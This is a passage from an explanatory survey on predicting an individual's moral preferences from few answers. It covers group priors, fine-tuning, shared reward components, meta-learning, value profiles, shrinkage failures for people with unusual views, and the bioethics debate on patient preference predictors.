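Pretraining on the group works well with real Moral Machine answers, though its accuracy seems to have reached a plateau. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on several million pooled answers. The network, which has 104,000 adjustable numbers, correctly predicted 77.1% of the answers to scenarios not used in training. A slightly larger version reached 77.5%. In 2019, a much simpler network by Agrawal and colleagues scored 77.4% on a different selection of answers.

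Both networks are group models, so they will mispredict the answers of people who disagree with the majority. An individual model tested on similar answers should therefore score clearly above 77% before anyone concludes that it has learned that person's own preferences.

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the second stage with real people in *When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*. They asked 200 participants to answer yes or no to 300 everyday dilemmas each, all described in words. They fine-tuned BERT on the pooled answers of 120 participants to get a group model, then fine-tuned a copy of it for each person on about 200 of that person's answers.

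They also mixed one group answer into the training data for every four personal ones. This also keeps the model near the group, like a prior whose strength is measured in answers. With 200 personal answers, the group contributes about 50. At the same ratio, someone with eight answers would have only two group answers mixed in, which is far too weak a prior for so little data.

The individual models predicted people's own answers correctly 63.4% of the time, 3.2 points more than the group model's 60.2%, although a figure caption in the paper gives the average improvement as 2%. Deng and colleagues reserved 60 dilemmas per person for testing, but they also set aside part of each person's training data for validation, and it isn't clear whether these scores come from the test or the validation data. If they come from the validation data, and Deng and colleagues also used that data to decide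 when to stop training, the 63.4% is somewhat too high.

The gain came from the dilemmas that divided people most. On dilemmas where people largely agreed or were moderately divided, the individual models did slightly worse than the group model. One would expect this from a prior without a spread. Fine-tuning moved the models even on questions where people hardly differ, which mostly added noise.

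In a follow-up experiment, Deng and colleagues tested the differences between people directly. They picked dilemmas on which two participants' models gave opposite predictions, and put them to both participants. The two disagreed in 43% of cases, compared with 37% for dilemmas picked with a model that had no fine-tuning. When they did disagree, each gave the answer their own model had predicted in 77% of cases, compared with 48% without fine-tuning. A group model can't predict who will be on which side, so the individual models had learned something personal. The comparison doesn't measure how much fine-tuning improved accuracy, though, because it leaves out how often the group model was right on the same dilemmas.

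These models had 25 times as many answers per person as the simulated visitors gave. The kidney data would allow a test closer to the usual case, where each person gives few answers. One could pretrain a network on 131 of the 132 respondents, fine-tune it on 20 answers from the remaining one, and repeat this for each respondent. The baseline would be the 82.44% that Dickerson and colleagues reached on the other 20 answers without any pretraining.

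## Learning in advance how people differ

Plain pretraining gives a network a starting point but no information about how people differ from it. The group's answers contain that information if the researcher records who gave each answer. If visitors who save infants also tend to save pregnant women, a model can learn this pattern from everyone's answers and then estimate Anna's preferences from only a few of hers.

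Much of the recent work on this idea is about predicting which of two chatbot replies a particular user would prefer. The same formulas apply to moral dilemmas, but the results may not hold there.

### A few shared components

Suppose Moral Machine visitors differ mainly in two tendencies, one about age and one about obeying the law. Each tendency, or component, is a complete list of weights, the same for everyone. Each person's weights are a mixture of the two. The components below are invented.

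| | Elderly people | Children | Crossing on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age component | −0.4 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Law component | +0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 × age + 0.6 × law | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

The last row contains Anna's weights from the earlier examples, so 0.8 and 0.6 describe her completely. Each scenario also reduces to two numbers. In the scenario with the three elderly jaywalkers, the numbers are −2.2 for the age component and −0.9 for the law component, and 0.8 × (−2.2) + 0.6 × (−0.9) is −2.3, as before.

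*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) gives the general formula for chatbot replies:

U = Δᵀ V w

Here Δ is the difference between the two replies' embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent the replies. V is a table shared by all users, with one column for each component, and w is the short list of one user's weights.

Sharing components greatly reduces the number of weights when there are thousands of features. The eight-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 encodes a text as 4,096 numbers. With these numbers as features, separate choice models for 640 people would need about 2.6 million weights. Models with two shared components would need 8,192 numbers in V and 1,280 personal weights, and each new person would add only two more.

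Sharing also makes a good fit more informative. A model with 18 free weights can reproduce all 256 possible patterns of eight answers, but one with two fixed components can reproduce at most 16, so a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed.

The disadvantage is that some people are not a mixture of the components. Anna's double had weights of +2.0, +0.8 and −2.5. To match the last two, the model would need 0.8 of the age component and 5 of the law component, which would make her weight for elderly people +0.68 instead of +2.0. More answers can't correct this error, because the model allows no variation in that direction. A hierarchical model with a full covariance matrix would eventually reach her true weights.

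*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the components and the personal weights together, by maximum likelihood, from one set of users. For a new user, it keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights. These weights must be zero or positive and add up to one, so with two components there is only one number to fit.

That restriction would fit Anna poorly, since 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1.4. Scaling them down to add up to one keeps her priorities but raises her probability of swerving in the jaywalker scenario from 9% to 16%. The learned components can be larger to suit the average user, but the rule makes it hard to represent two people with the same priorities who differ in consistency.

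Other versions change what people share or what the model estimates about each person. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), each user's changes to a network are the product of a shared matrix and a smaller personal one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a probability distribution over a new user's weights instead of a single best set. This suits short questionnaires because a few answers usually fit many different sets of weights.

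### Practising on other people

Even two weights can overfit if the person has given only three or four answers. Meta-learning reduces this risk by practising the adaptation on other people first. The best-known version is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017:

1. Pick a few people from the group and divide each person's answers into two sets.
2. For each person, copy the starting model and take one or a few gradient steps on the first set. This is the inner loop.
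3. Measure each adapted copy's error on that person's second set, and change the starting model slightly so that the total error falls. This is the outer loop.
4. Repeat with other people.

For Anna, the researcher only carries out the inner loop, starting from the finished model. With θ for the starting parameters and θᵢ for person i's adapted ones, the two updates are

θᵢ = θ − α × (slope of the first-set error at θ)

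θ ← θ − β × (slope of the total second-set error, as θ changes)

where α and β are step sizes. The second update has to take into account that moving the start also changes the result of the inner loop. For a single weight with curvature λ, moving the start by one unit moves the adapted weight by 1 − αλ units.

Pretraining optimizes the starting point for predictions made before any adaptation, while meta-learning optimizes it for predictions made afterwards. The difference matters for the two groups described earlier, which pretraining can't tell apart. In one group everybody saves the infant with a probability of 73%, and in the other 73% of people always save the infant and the rest never do.

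A minimal example is a network with a shared number s and a personal number w, where U = s × w for a choice that saves one infant. The inner loop changes only w, in one step of size 0.1.

| s | Starting w | Before any answer | After the person saves an infant | After the person doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 73% | 74% | 72% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 73% | 98% | 0.2% |

Both versions make the same prediction at the start, so pretraining does not favour either. The outer loop does, because it measures predictions after the step. In the group where everyone has the same probability, it produces a small s, so that one answer changes the prediction little. In the divided group, it produces a large s, so that one answer is enough to tell which kind of person gave it. The starting model therefore includes information about how much people differ, although none of its parameters is a variance.

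### The connection with hierarchical models

Grant and colleagues show that the outer loop approximates a standard way of estimating a hierarchical model. In empirical Bayes, the best description of the group is the one that makes everyone's answers most probable:

P(answers | group) = product over people of ∫ P(person's answers | weights) × P(weights | group) d(weights)

The integral averages over all the weights that might describe a person. It is rarely possible to compute for a network, so MAML uses only the one set of weights the inner loop produces. As in fine-tuning, these weights are a compromise between the starting model and the person's answers.

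A single set of weights is a good substitute for the average if the answers determine the weights well. Eight answers usually aren't enough for that, so the approximation is least accurate when the group prior is most needed. Grant and colleagues propose a correction that accounts for how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their adapted values, and report that it improves results on a benchmark for learning from few examples.

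They also describe a way to learn the spread more directly. In the earlier infant example, λ and the variance between people were both 0.5. One gradient step of size 0.4 moves Anna's weight 20% of the way towards her own best fit, exactly as a prior with that variance does. A step of size 1.0 moves it 50% of the way, as a prior with a variance of 2.0 would. Ordinary MAML uses one step size for every weight, but the outer loop could learn a matrix of step sizes. Its diagonal would reflect how much people differ on each weight, and its other entries could link the weights for infants and pregnancy, much like the covariances in Σ.

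### Meta Reward Modeling

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines shared components with MAML in a method called Meta Reward Modeling. A "reward" here is the score a model gives to a chatbot's reply. Each user has their own weights for two shared reward functions. The inner loop updates these weights by one step, and the outer loop changes both the weights' starting values and the reward functions.

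Cai and colleagues used two datasets, neither of them about moral dilemmas. PRISM contains people's choices between chatbot replies, and after filtering it had 1,287 users with about six dialogues each. The other dataset contains 40 people's judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. In each dataset, they used half of the people for training and treated the other half as new users. They kept half of each person's data for testing, which left about three dialogues per new user for adaptation on PRISM. On Reddit, they limited the adaptation data to 50 answers per new user.

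The table gives the accuracy for new users, averaged over 20 random divisions into training users and new users.

| Model | PRISM | Reddit, 100 answers per training user |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model as it is | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Group model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Mixture of typical users | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Shared components without meta-learning (LoRe) | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Written persona | 63.4% | 66.3% |
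| Written persona with fine-tuning | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Earlier choices, summarised as a list of numbers | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| Earlier choices, given directly to a network | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% |

On PRISM, four of the six competing personalised methods did worse than the group model, one equalled it, and one was 0.3 points better. Most of these methods probably failed to improve on the group model because they overfitted to the user's few choices. LoRe lost 1.1 points on PRISM but gained 0.8 on Reddit, where people had given more answers.

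Meta Reward Modeling had an individual gain of 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 points on Reddit. The paper's highest figures, 65.2% and 69.6%, come from a version that uses a newer pretrained embedding model, while most baselines used the older one. They therefore overstate the gain from meta-learning, and they are the only results the paper marks as a statistically significant improvement.

Removing parts of the method helps explain the gain. With separately trained weights instead of meta-learning, accuracy for new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, which is below the group model. So more than half of the 1.8-point gain from meta-learning only made up for what the personal weights had lost. MAML on an ordinary small network, without shared components, reached 63.8%, so meta-learning alone didn't beat the group model either.

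With a single reward function, a user's weight can change how confident the predictions are but not which reply the model favours, unless the weight is negative. In terms of accuracy, such a model is nearly a group model. Cai and colleagues report that using two functions instead of one improves accuracy only slightly, and that adding more makes no noticeable difference. Some of the lead over the ordinary group model may therefore come from better training of the shared part.

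### Extra weight for people who are hard to learn

A model trained to minimise the average error may neglect people with unusual preferences. To counteract this, Cai and colleagues multiply each person's second-set error L in the outer loop by

1 / (1 + e^(−(L − τ)/γ))

where τ is the median error in the current batch of users and γ is 0.5. A person at the median counts with a factor of 0.5, someone whose error is 0.5 higher with 0.73, and someone whose error is 0.5 lower with 0.27. Cai and colleagues also tried ignoring the easier users completely, but this worked less well.

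The adjustment raised the average accuracy for new PRISM users from 64.5% to 64.9%. Among the 10% of users with the worst results, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 37.9%.

Luck can produce an accuracy below 50% even if the model hasn't learned these people's preferences backwards. Suppose the model had a 65% chance of predicting each answer correctly for every user, and each user had ten test answers. The tenth of users with the lowest scores would still average about 37%, by chance alone. Testing the same people on further answers would show whether they really are harder to predict.

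### A test with the wrong person's answers

Researchers can check whether meta-learning has learned to use a person's answers by training the method again with each person's inner-loop answers replaced by someone else's. If it performs just as well, the person's own answers weren't helping.

In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) applied this control to a language model with fixed parameters. Their method optimises a written instruction that tells the model how to summarise a user's history. They tested it on 200 new users in each of two tasks, categorising texts and predicting ratings. The optimised instruction did not perform significantly better than the original or one optimised on mismatched histories. In the rating task, showing the model the user's most relevant earlier ratings worked much better.

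They conclude that the training objective couldn't distinguish real user histories from mismatched ones. The evidence for this is limited, because there were only 30 validation users. The estimated effect of mismatching on the categorisation task was 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to +11.7, so the test could easily have missed a useful effect. Still, the mismatched-history control is easy to run, and the ablations of Meta Reward Modeling don't include it.

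### A layer for each annotator

*Learning Moral Diversity* is closer to morality, though its data are labels for texts rather than choices between outcomes. Twenty-three trained annotators labelled 35,108 tweets for five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each foundation, the model predicts whether a given annotator saw the virtue, the corresponding vice, or neither in a tweet. The model uses one BERT for all annotators and adds a small separate layer on top for each.

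In the simpler version, each annotator's layer has three numbers, which make each of the three labels more or less likely regardless of the tweet. In the larger version, the layer has 771 numbers, and its effect can depend on what the tweet says. The scores below are macro F1, which measures how well a model finds each label without overusing it and counts all three labels equally. A model that nearly always answered "neither" would score misleadingly well on plain accuracy.

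| Foundation | Group model | Three numbers per annotator | 771 numbers per annotator | Gain from 771 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | +16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | +14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | +7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | +7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | +5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | +10.2 |

The average gain of 10.2 points is much larger than any on PRISM, but the annotators had labelled an average of about 5,000 tweets each. The gains were largest for purity and authority, on which the annotators also agreed less than they did on care and fairness.

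Some of the gain has little to do with moral views. The three numbers mostly reflect how readily an annotator uses each label, and replacing them with the annotator's label frequencies worked about as well. The larger layer's further six points must come from how its output varies with the tweet. But annotators labelled different collections of tweets, some of which didn't overlap, so an annotator's layer may have learned something about the topics in their collection as well as about the person.

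The experiment tested predictions on new tweets, but not for new annotators. A researcher would have to fit a layer for each new annotator. Fitting three numbers per foundation might be feasible with a few dozen labels, but 771 would be too many parameters for so little data. Golazizian and colleagues (2024), whom the paper cites, studied how to add new annotators using a few labels.

### A description in words

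A person can also be described in text. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave a language model some of a person's ratings and prompted it to list the values that might explain them. A second language model then predicted the person's other ratings from this list, called a value profile. They trained only the second model, on half of the people, and tested it on the rest. It can therefore predict a new person's ratings from their profile without further training.

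Their largest dataset contains answers by about 10,000 Americans to a survey with 77 opinion questions. With different information about a new person, the second model reached these accuracies:

| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (group model) | 52.0% |
| One answer | 53.9% |
| Up to 4 answers | 58.0% |
| Up to 8 answers | 60.0% |
| Up to 32 answers | 62.3% |
| Value profile by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3% |
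| The better-fitting of two standard profiles | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 61.0% |
| Value profile and demographic details | 62.4% |

Eight answers bring an individual gain of eight points here, compared with less than one on PRISM. Sorensen and colleagues chose two standard profiles for the whole population and assigned each person to one of them, and this alone brought 7.3 points. One group was mostly liberal and the other almost entirely conservative. This suggests that people in this dataset differ mainly along one line, from liberal to conservative, so a few answers are enough to place someone on it.

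The task was also easier than predicting answers to new scenarios. Everyone had answered the same questions, so the model's training data already included thousands of other people's answers to each test question.

Sorensen and colleagues measured how much information a profile preserves by comparing the average log-loss on new answers. The loss was 0.987 with no information about the person, 0.829 with up to 32 of their answers, and 0.870 with a profile, so the profile kept 74% of the improvement from the answers. The profiles drew on an average of about 36 answers per person but predicted only about as well as eight original answers. However, a person can read and correct their profile, which is useful because the same answers can fit several sets of values and the first model's instructions explicitly allow speculation.

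Dickerson and colleagues found that language models hardly benefited from seeing 20 of a person's kidney decisions. Those models had not been trained on other respondents' decisions, while the second model here had learned from thousands of people how earlier answers relate to later ones. This training may explain much of the difference, though political opinions may also be easier to infer than preferences about kidney patients.

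One of the six datasets, ValuePrism, is labelled "moral judgments", but each of its raters is a value, right or duty, such as individual liberty, rather than a person. Each judgement records whether an action is moral from that point of view. The results show that a model can infer a principle from judgements based on it, but not that it can infer the mixture of principles one person follows.

### What each method requires

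All of these methods need to know who in the group gave which answer, which plain pretraining doesn't.

| Method | From the group | From a new person | Tested on new people? | Tested on moral judgements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared components | Answers from many people | Enough answers to fit a few weights | Yes | No |
| Meta-learning | Enough answers per person to divide into two sets | A few answers for one or more gradient steps | Yes | No |
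| Annotator layers | Thousands of labels per person in the experiment | Enough labels to fit a new layer | No | Yes, on moral labels for tweets |
| Value profiles | Ratings from many people to train the second model | A few ratings, or a description of their own values | Yes | Only with values in place of people |

None of these experiments used people's answers to moral dilemmas, but the Moral Machine data would suit meta-learning well. The inner loop could use the first eight answers in a session and the outer loop the last five, just as Kim and colleagues split them for training and testing. Meta-learning could also train on more than a million visitors, compared with about 640 people in the PRISM experiment.

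## When the group is a poor guide to the person

Shrinkage can give someone with unusual preferences an estimated weight with the wrong sign. Clara, for example, would rather save an adult than an infant because she thinks an adult has more plans and ties to lose. In scenarios that set one infant against one adult, her true weight for the infant is −1.5. As in the earlier infant example, the group mean is 1.0, the variance between people is 0.5, and the sampling variance is 2.0.

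Clara's own answers therefore get a share of 0.2, and her estimate is on average

1.0 + 0.2 × (−1.5 − 1.0) = 0.5

The model then gives a 62% probability that she will save the infant, when the true probability is 18%. Her share would have to rise to 0.4 for the average estimate to reach zero. That requires lowering the sampling variance to 0.75, which takes about 2.7 times as many answers, and the estimate would still have the wrong sign half the time.

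Across the whole group, the same prior does far more good than harm:

| | Own answers only | With the group prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error across the group | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Share of the group whose weight gets the right sign | 75% | 92% |
| Clara's expected squared error | 2.00 | 4.08 |
| Chance that Clara's weight gets the right sign | 86% | 4% |

With so little data, the model gives nearly everyone a positive weight. This is right for the 92% of people who have one, but wrong for almost all of the other 8%.

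If weights followed this normal distribution, only about one person in 5,000 would have a weight as low as Clara's. A researcher who keeps finding people like her should suspect that the prior is wrong.

### How a group can mislead

A group prior can assume the wrong shape for the distribution. Suppose 95% of people have weights around 1.13 and the other 5% have weights around −1.5, with a variance of 0.17 within each cluster. The overall mean is 1.0 and the overall variance is 0.5, so a normal prior fitted to this group is the same one that worked badly for Clara, even though one person in 20 now belongs to a cluster centred on her weight. Skewed populations cause similar problems. In 2020 simulations by Wiedeman and colleagues, a hierarchical model that assumed a normal distribution performed worse than a plain group network.

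A prior that describes one group perfectly can also be wrong for someone from another group. Awad and colleagues found that the preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. A prior estimated from French visitors would probably overstate a typical Japanese visitor's preference for saving the young.

Finally, a person may hold the opposite of a common preference rather than a stronger or weaker form of it. A normal prior allows for this but may treat it as very rare. Some models rule it out by allowing only positive weights, and then no number of answers will correct the error.

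### Stronger, weaker or reversed

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested whether people reweight common preferences or reverse them, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. People rated or compared faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. Because none of these are moral judgements, the results suggest what to look for in moral data but don't establish what we would find.

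The study compares four models, each of which allows everything the previous one does and something more:

| Model | How people may differ in their ratings |
|---|---|
| D0 | Not at all (a group model) |
| D1 | In the size of each weight, but not its sign |
| D2 | In the size and sign of each weight |
| D3 | As in D2, plus a personal adjustment for each item |

Eight numbers describe each item and four describe each person. One network takes a few of a person's judgements and produces the four numbers, and a second network turns them into weights. In training, Higashi repeatedly split each person's judgements in two, inferred the four numbers from one part and scored the predictions on the other. This resembles meta-learning, except that the model adapts to a new person without gradient steps. All tests used people who were not in the training data.

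The table shows how well the models did after seeing a few judgements from each new person. In the task where people pick the odd one out of three faces, accuracy is the share of choices the models predicted correctly. For the other tasks, the scores are correlations between predicted and actual ratings.

| Task | Judgements used | Other people's average | D1 | Gain of D1 over D0 | Further gain of D2 |
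|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of faces | 20 | 0.590 | 0.622 | +0.033 | +0.001 |
| Similarity of faces (accuracy) | 20 | 58.8% | 65.0% | +6.1 points | −0.9 points |
| Artworks | 20 | 0.435 | 0.523 | +0.092 | +0.011 |
| Artworks | 100 | 0.435 | 0.554 | +0.123 | +0.021 |
| Jokes | 20 | 0.341 | 0.381 | +0.039 | +0.004 |

The gains extended to new items. For faces that Higashi had not used to train the model or adapt it to the person, the correlation for attractiveness rose from 0.416 to 0.441, and accuracy on similarity rose from 57.4% to 62.9%. For artworks, the gain was as large on new images as on familiar ones. But the personal adjustments in D3 did not help with new faces in any dataset.

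D1 beat the group model in eight of the ten datasets, though for photographs it needed 100 ratings. In one of the two exceptions, 60 people had each rated 5,500 faces, and they agreed so closely that even 500 ratings from a new person brought no gain.

Allowing reversal did not improve predictions for most of the face data. Some people may still have reversed a preference, because D1 learns its own features and can learn the same feature twice with opposite signs. It can then represent a reversal by giving one copy more weight than the other for that person. This happened in the art data, where 16% of raters ended up with a reversed preference even though the model was meant to rule that out.

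Higashi therefore also estimated each rater's weights directly, with a separate regression on that person's own ratings (a median of 383 for artworks), and compared them with the population's weights. Two percentages from this check are easy to confuse:

- **9.6% of the art raters had weights that pointed away from the population's overall.** The measure is the cosine: multiply the two lists of weights entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists. It is negative when the disagreements outweigh the agreements.
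- **28% were on the opposite side from the population along one direction**, the one along which raters differed most. It ran from figurative to abstract art and accounted for 64% of the variation in their weights. Someone can be on the opposite side here and still agree with the population about enough else to have a positive cosine.

The 28% were the tail of a single group rather than a separate camp. The distribution had one peak, and its mean was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero. A normal curve with that mean puts 27% of people on the other side of zero without any second cluster. In Clara's group, the mean is 1.41 standard deviations from zero, so only 8% have a negative weight.

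For faces, 1.6% of the 2,501 attractiveness raters had a negative cosine, and none of the 60 people with thousands of ratings did. Forcing everyone's weights to have the same signs as the population's raised the correlation for the 2,501 raters by 0.045, because it reduced overfitting. For artworks, the same restriction lowered the correlation by 0.046.

If moral preferences behave similarly, a ban on reversal would help with features on which nearly everyone leans the same way, such as saving humans over pets, because it would protect the estimate from slips. It would do more damage where the average preference is weak compared with the differences between people.

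### The same artworks with different raters

The size of the reversed minority depended on who the raters were. Another 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, had rated 2,345 of the same artworks. Only 3.1% of these raters had a negative cosine. With 100 ratings per person, the gain of D1 over D0 was 0.028, compared with 0.123 in the mostly European original sample. When Higashi cut the original sample to 129 people, the gain was still at least 0.093, so sample size doesn't explain the difference, which could come from culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale.

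A model trained on the original sample predicted the students' ratings slightly better than a model trained on other students (0.508 against 0.501). The original sample was over four times as large and more varied, and the model could adapt to 100 ratings from each student. With enough data from the person, a large, varied group may be a better source of patterns than a smaller group of more similar people.

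Using one other person's profile was riskier than using the group's. In an experiment where participants arranged faces by similarity, predictions of a participant's arrangements had an average correlation of 0.259 when they used another participant's four numbers, 0.302 when they used the population's, and 0.352 when they used the participant's own. The more the two people's numbers differed, the worse the predictions were.

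Choosing a reference group by age or gender would hardly have helped either, because the four numbers were almost unrelated to such attributes. This may not hold for moral judgements. Demographic details helped considerably in the survey of American opinions used by Sorensen and colleagues.

A researcher also can't assume that people who are contrarian in one domain will be contrarian in another. The students had rated fashion and landscapes as well, and those whose preferences in art were opposite to the group's were no more likely than others to show this reversal in the other two domains.

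### Moral ratings in the United States

Clearer Thinking, which makes free online tools for self-understanding, has collected enough moral judgements from each person to study such differences. *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data* (Over and Greenberg, 2025) describes 359 Americans who each rated about 130 of 323 short scenarios from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral).

The ratings of many scenarios don't form a bell curve. *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* reports that 26% of all ratings were exactly 0 or 5, and that 77% of the scenarios received both of these ratings. In one scenario, a car kills someone's dog and the owner cooks and eats the dog. The two most common ratings were the extremes, with 26% of people choosing 5 and 8% choosing 0. The average standard deviation across the scenarios was about 1.2, not far below the 1.46 that an even spread over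 the scale would give.

The 77% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each scenario had roughly 145 raters, so one person misreading it could add a 0 or a 5. In a scenario about a dishonest promise to repay a loan, one person chose 0 and the next-lowest rating was 1.2. Two peaks in the ratings also don't imply two peaks in people's weights. The scale stops at 0 and 5, so people with strong views cluster at the ends even if their underlying views form a bell curve. A researcher would have to look at the distribution of the weights to tell whether it has two peaks.

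Over and Greenberg estimated such weights with a small linear regression for each person. The features were 15 moral dimensions, such as dishonesty, loyalty and impurity, and two language models scored how strongly each scenario violated each one. The median R² was 0.47, so the model explained about half of the variation in a typical person's ratings. More than half of the participants needed eight dimensions or fewer. Over and Greenberg held back some ratings for testing, but they chose the 15 dimensions partly for how well they predicted these same participants' ratings, so the R² may be slightly too high. They also report no comparison with a group model, so it is unclear how much of the R² depends on fitting each person separately.

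These models can't show whether anyone reverses a moral preference, because Over and Greenberg, in *Research Report*, removed every dimension with a negative weight and refitted the model until only positive weights remained. They don't believe that real people think an act is better because it violates a moral principle. That is reasonable for causing emotional pain. I find it less obvious for authority, since some people may admire an act partly because it is defiant. The restriction probably reduces overfitting, as it did for faces, but it assumes an answer to the question that Higashi tested. The data are public, so someone could check by refitting the models without the restriction.

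### Remedies and their price

A mixture prior suits a population whose preferences have several peaks. It replaces the single bell curve with several, one for each cluster of people. The model calculates from Clara's answers how likely she is to belong to each cluster, then averages the estimates from the clusters, weighted by those probabilities.

A heavy-tailed prior still has one peak but assigns more probability to preferences far from the mean. Under a normal prior, the pull towards the mean grows in proportion to the distance from it. Under a double-exponential prior, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the pull is roughly constant for people far from the mean. With even heavier tails, the pull weakens as the distance grows.

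The table compares three priors with the same mean (1.0) and variance (0.5). The mixture has the two clusters described earlier, and Clara's own answers give −1.5 every time.

| Clara's data | Normal prior | Double-exponential prior | Mixture of two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Twice as much | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.38 |
| Four times as much | −0.25 | −0.52 | −1.31 |
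| Sixteen times as much | −1.00 | −1.25 | −1.50 |

None of the priors works well for Clara with the original amount of data. Under the mixture, her probability of belonging to the minority is still only 21%, because the majority is 19 times as large and some of its members will produce the same result by chance. With four times as much data, that probability is 90%.

The mixture did well here because I gave it the right clusters. A researcher would normally have to estimate their number, sizes and positions, and the mixture pulls anyone who falls between clusters towards one of them. In the earlier experiments, two standard profiles worked well for political opinions, but a mixture of typical users did worse than the group model on chatbot replies. A heavy-tailed prior needs no clusters, but it corrects extreme estimates too little if the group's preferences are normally distributed. Another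 option is to give hard-to-learn users extra weight in training, as Cai and colleagues did, though this helped their worst-served users only a little.

A simpler remedy keeps the prior unchanged but limits how far it can move anyone's estimate. In 1971, Efron and Morris pointed out that the usual Bayesian estimate does badly for someone far from the prior mean, and proposed compromises between that estimate and the person's own result. One such rule, in their later baseball study, shrinks each player's estimate as usual but never moves it more than a set distance from the player's own record.

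The errors below are on a scale where the noise in each player's record has a standard deviation of 1. With a limit of 0.68 standard deviations, the largest expected squared error for any one player fell from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 from using his own record alone. The limit kept 80% of the expected reduction in error from shrinkage. Efron and Morris also tried a looser limit that kept 90%.

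| Rule | Forecast for Clemente, who finished at .346 | Total squared error, 18 players | Largest error for one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own record only | .400 | 17.56 | 2.17 |
| Limit that keeps 80% of the savings | .351 | 5.83 | 1.49 |
| Limit that keeps 90% of the savings | .334 | 4.49 | 1.25 |
| Shrinkage without a limit | .290 | 5.01 | 1.08 |

The looser limit had the lowest total error, but the sample was small and deliberately included an exceptional player. The last column shows the largest error, which was always for Thurman Munson, who began the season at .178 and finished at .316. He had been unlucky early on, so the group was a better guide to him than his own record, and any limit on shrinkage made his forecast worse. A limit affects unusual and unlucky players in the same way because their early records look alike.

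The same is true of Clara and a typical person who happens to make two slips. In her group, a limit that keeps 80% of the group prior's reduction in average error stops any estimate from moving more than 1.1 from the result based on that person's judgements alone. The estimate of Clara's weight then has the right sign 61% of the time instead of 4%, and her expected squared error falls from 4.1 to 2.4. The average error across the group rises from 0.40 to 0.72, and the limit changes the estimates of nearly four people in ten, making most of those estimates less accurate.

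### Predicting a patient's wishes from other people's

Bioethicists have debated a similar trade-off for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Doctors usually ask relatives what such a patient would have wanted. In a 2006 review, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly about 68% of the time.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed supplementing relatives' judgement with a patient preference predictor. This statistical model would estimate a patient's wishes from the preferences of people with similar characteristics, such as age and religion. It amounts to a group prior with no personal answers to correct it. They argue that more patients would get the treatment they would have chosen if the model proved more accurate than relatives, and that it could also spare relatives some of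 the distress of deciding.

Critics reply that accuracy isn't all that matters. In the same year, Stephen John questioned which categories such a model may sort patients into. Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) compared the predictor to a court that decides a case on statistics alone. Many people think a bus company shouldn't be held liable for an accident with an unidentified bus just because it owns most of the buses in town. Sharadin concluded that anyone who objects to such evidence in court should also worry about using it at the bedside. Jakob Mainz (2023) added that some patients may not want anyone to predict their preferences in this way, even if the prediction is correct.

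In 2024, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, answered part of this criticism by proposing a personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned on material from the individual patient, such as emails, social media posts and records of earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions would reflect the patient's own values and would probably be more accurate. In *It is not about autonomy*, Marco Annoni objects that giving patients the treatment they would have preferred is not the same as respecting their autonomy, which they can no longer exercise. He thinks such tools could still be justified for other reasons, such as honouring the patient's identity or making the decision easier for relatives.

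Personalisation answers the objection about statistics only to the extent that the patient's own material determines the prediction. A fine-tuned language model still starts from what other people wrote. If the patient never wrote anything relevant to life support, the prediction may come almost entirely from the group, even if it is worded in the patient's style. For a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions, a model with no data on the patient's religion could make a wrong prediction with high confidence about a life-or-death decision.

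I think the case for using the group is strongest when nobody can ask the person any more, because ignoring the group would mean more mistakes overall. The case is much weaker for Clara, who can still answer questions. If her original estimate rests on two answers about infants, six more would give the researcher four times as much data, enough for the estimate to have the right sign on average even with the normal prior.

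## Testing the individual model on new scenarios

How much we learn from testing Clara's model on held-out answers depends on how different the test scenarios are from the training scenarios and whether a simpler model would have predicted the same answers.

### Four tests of rising difficulty

| Test answers | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of scenario | The model predicts this person within this questionnaire | Whether the weights are right |
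| New combinations of familiar features | The weights still work when features combine differently | Whether they apply to other decisions |
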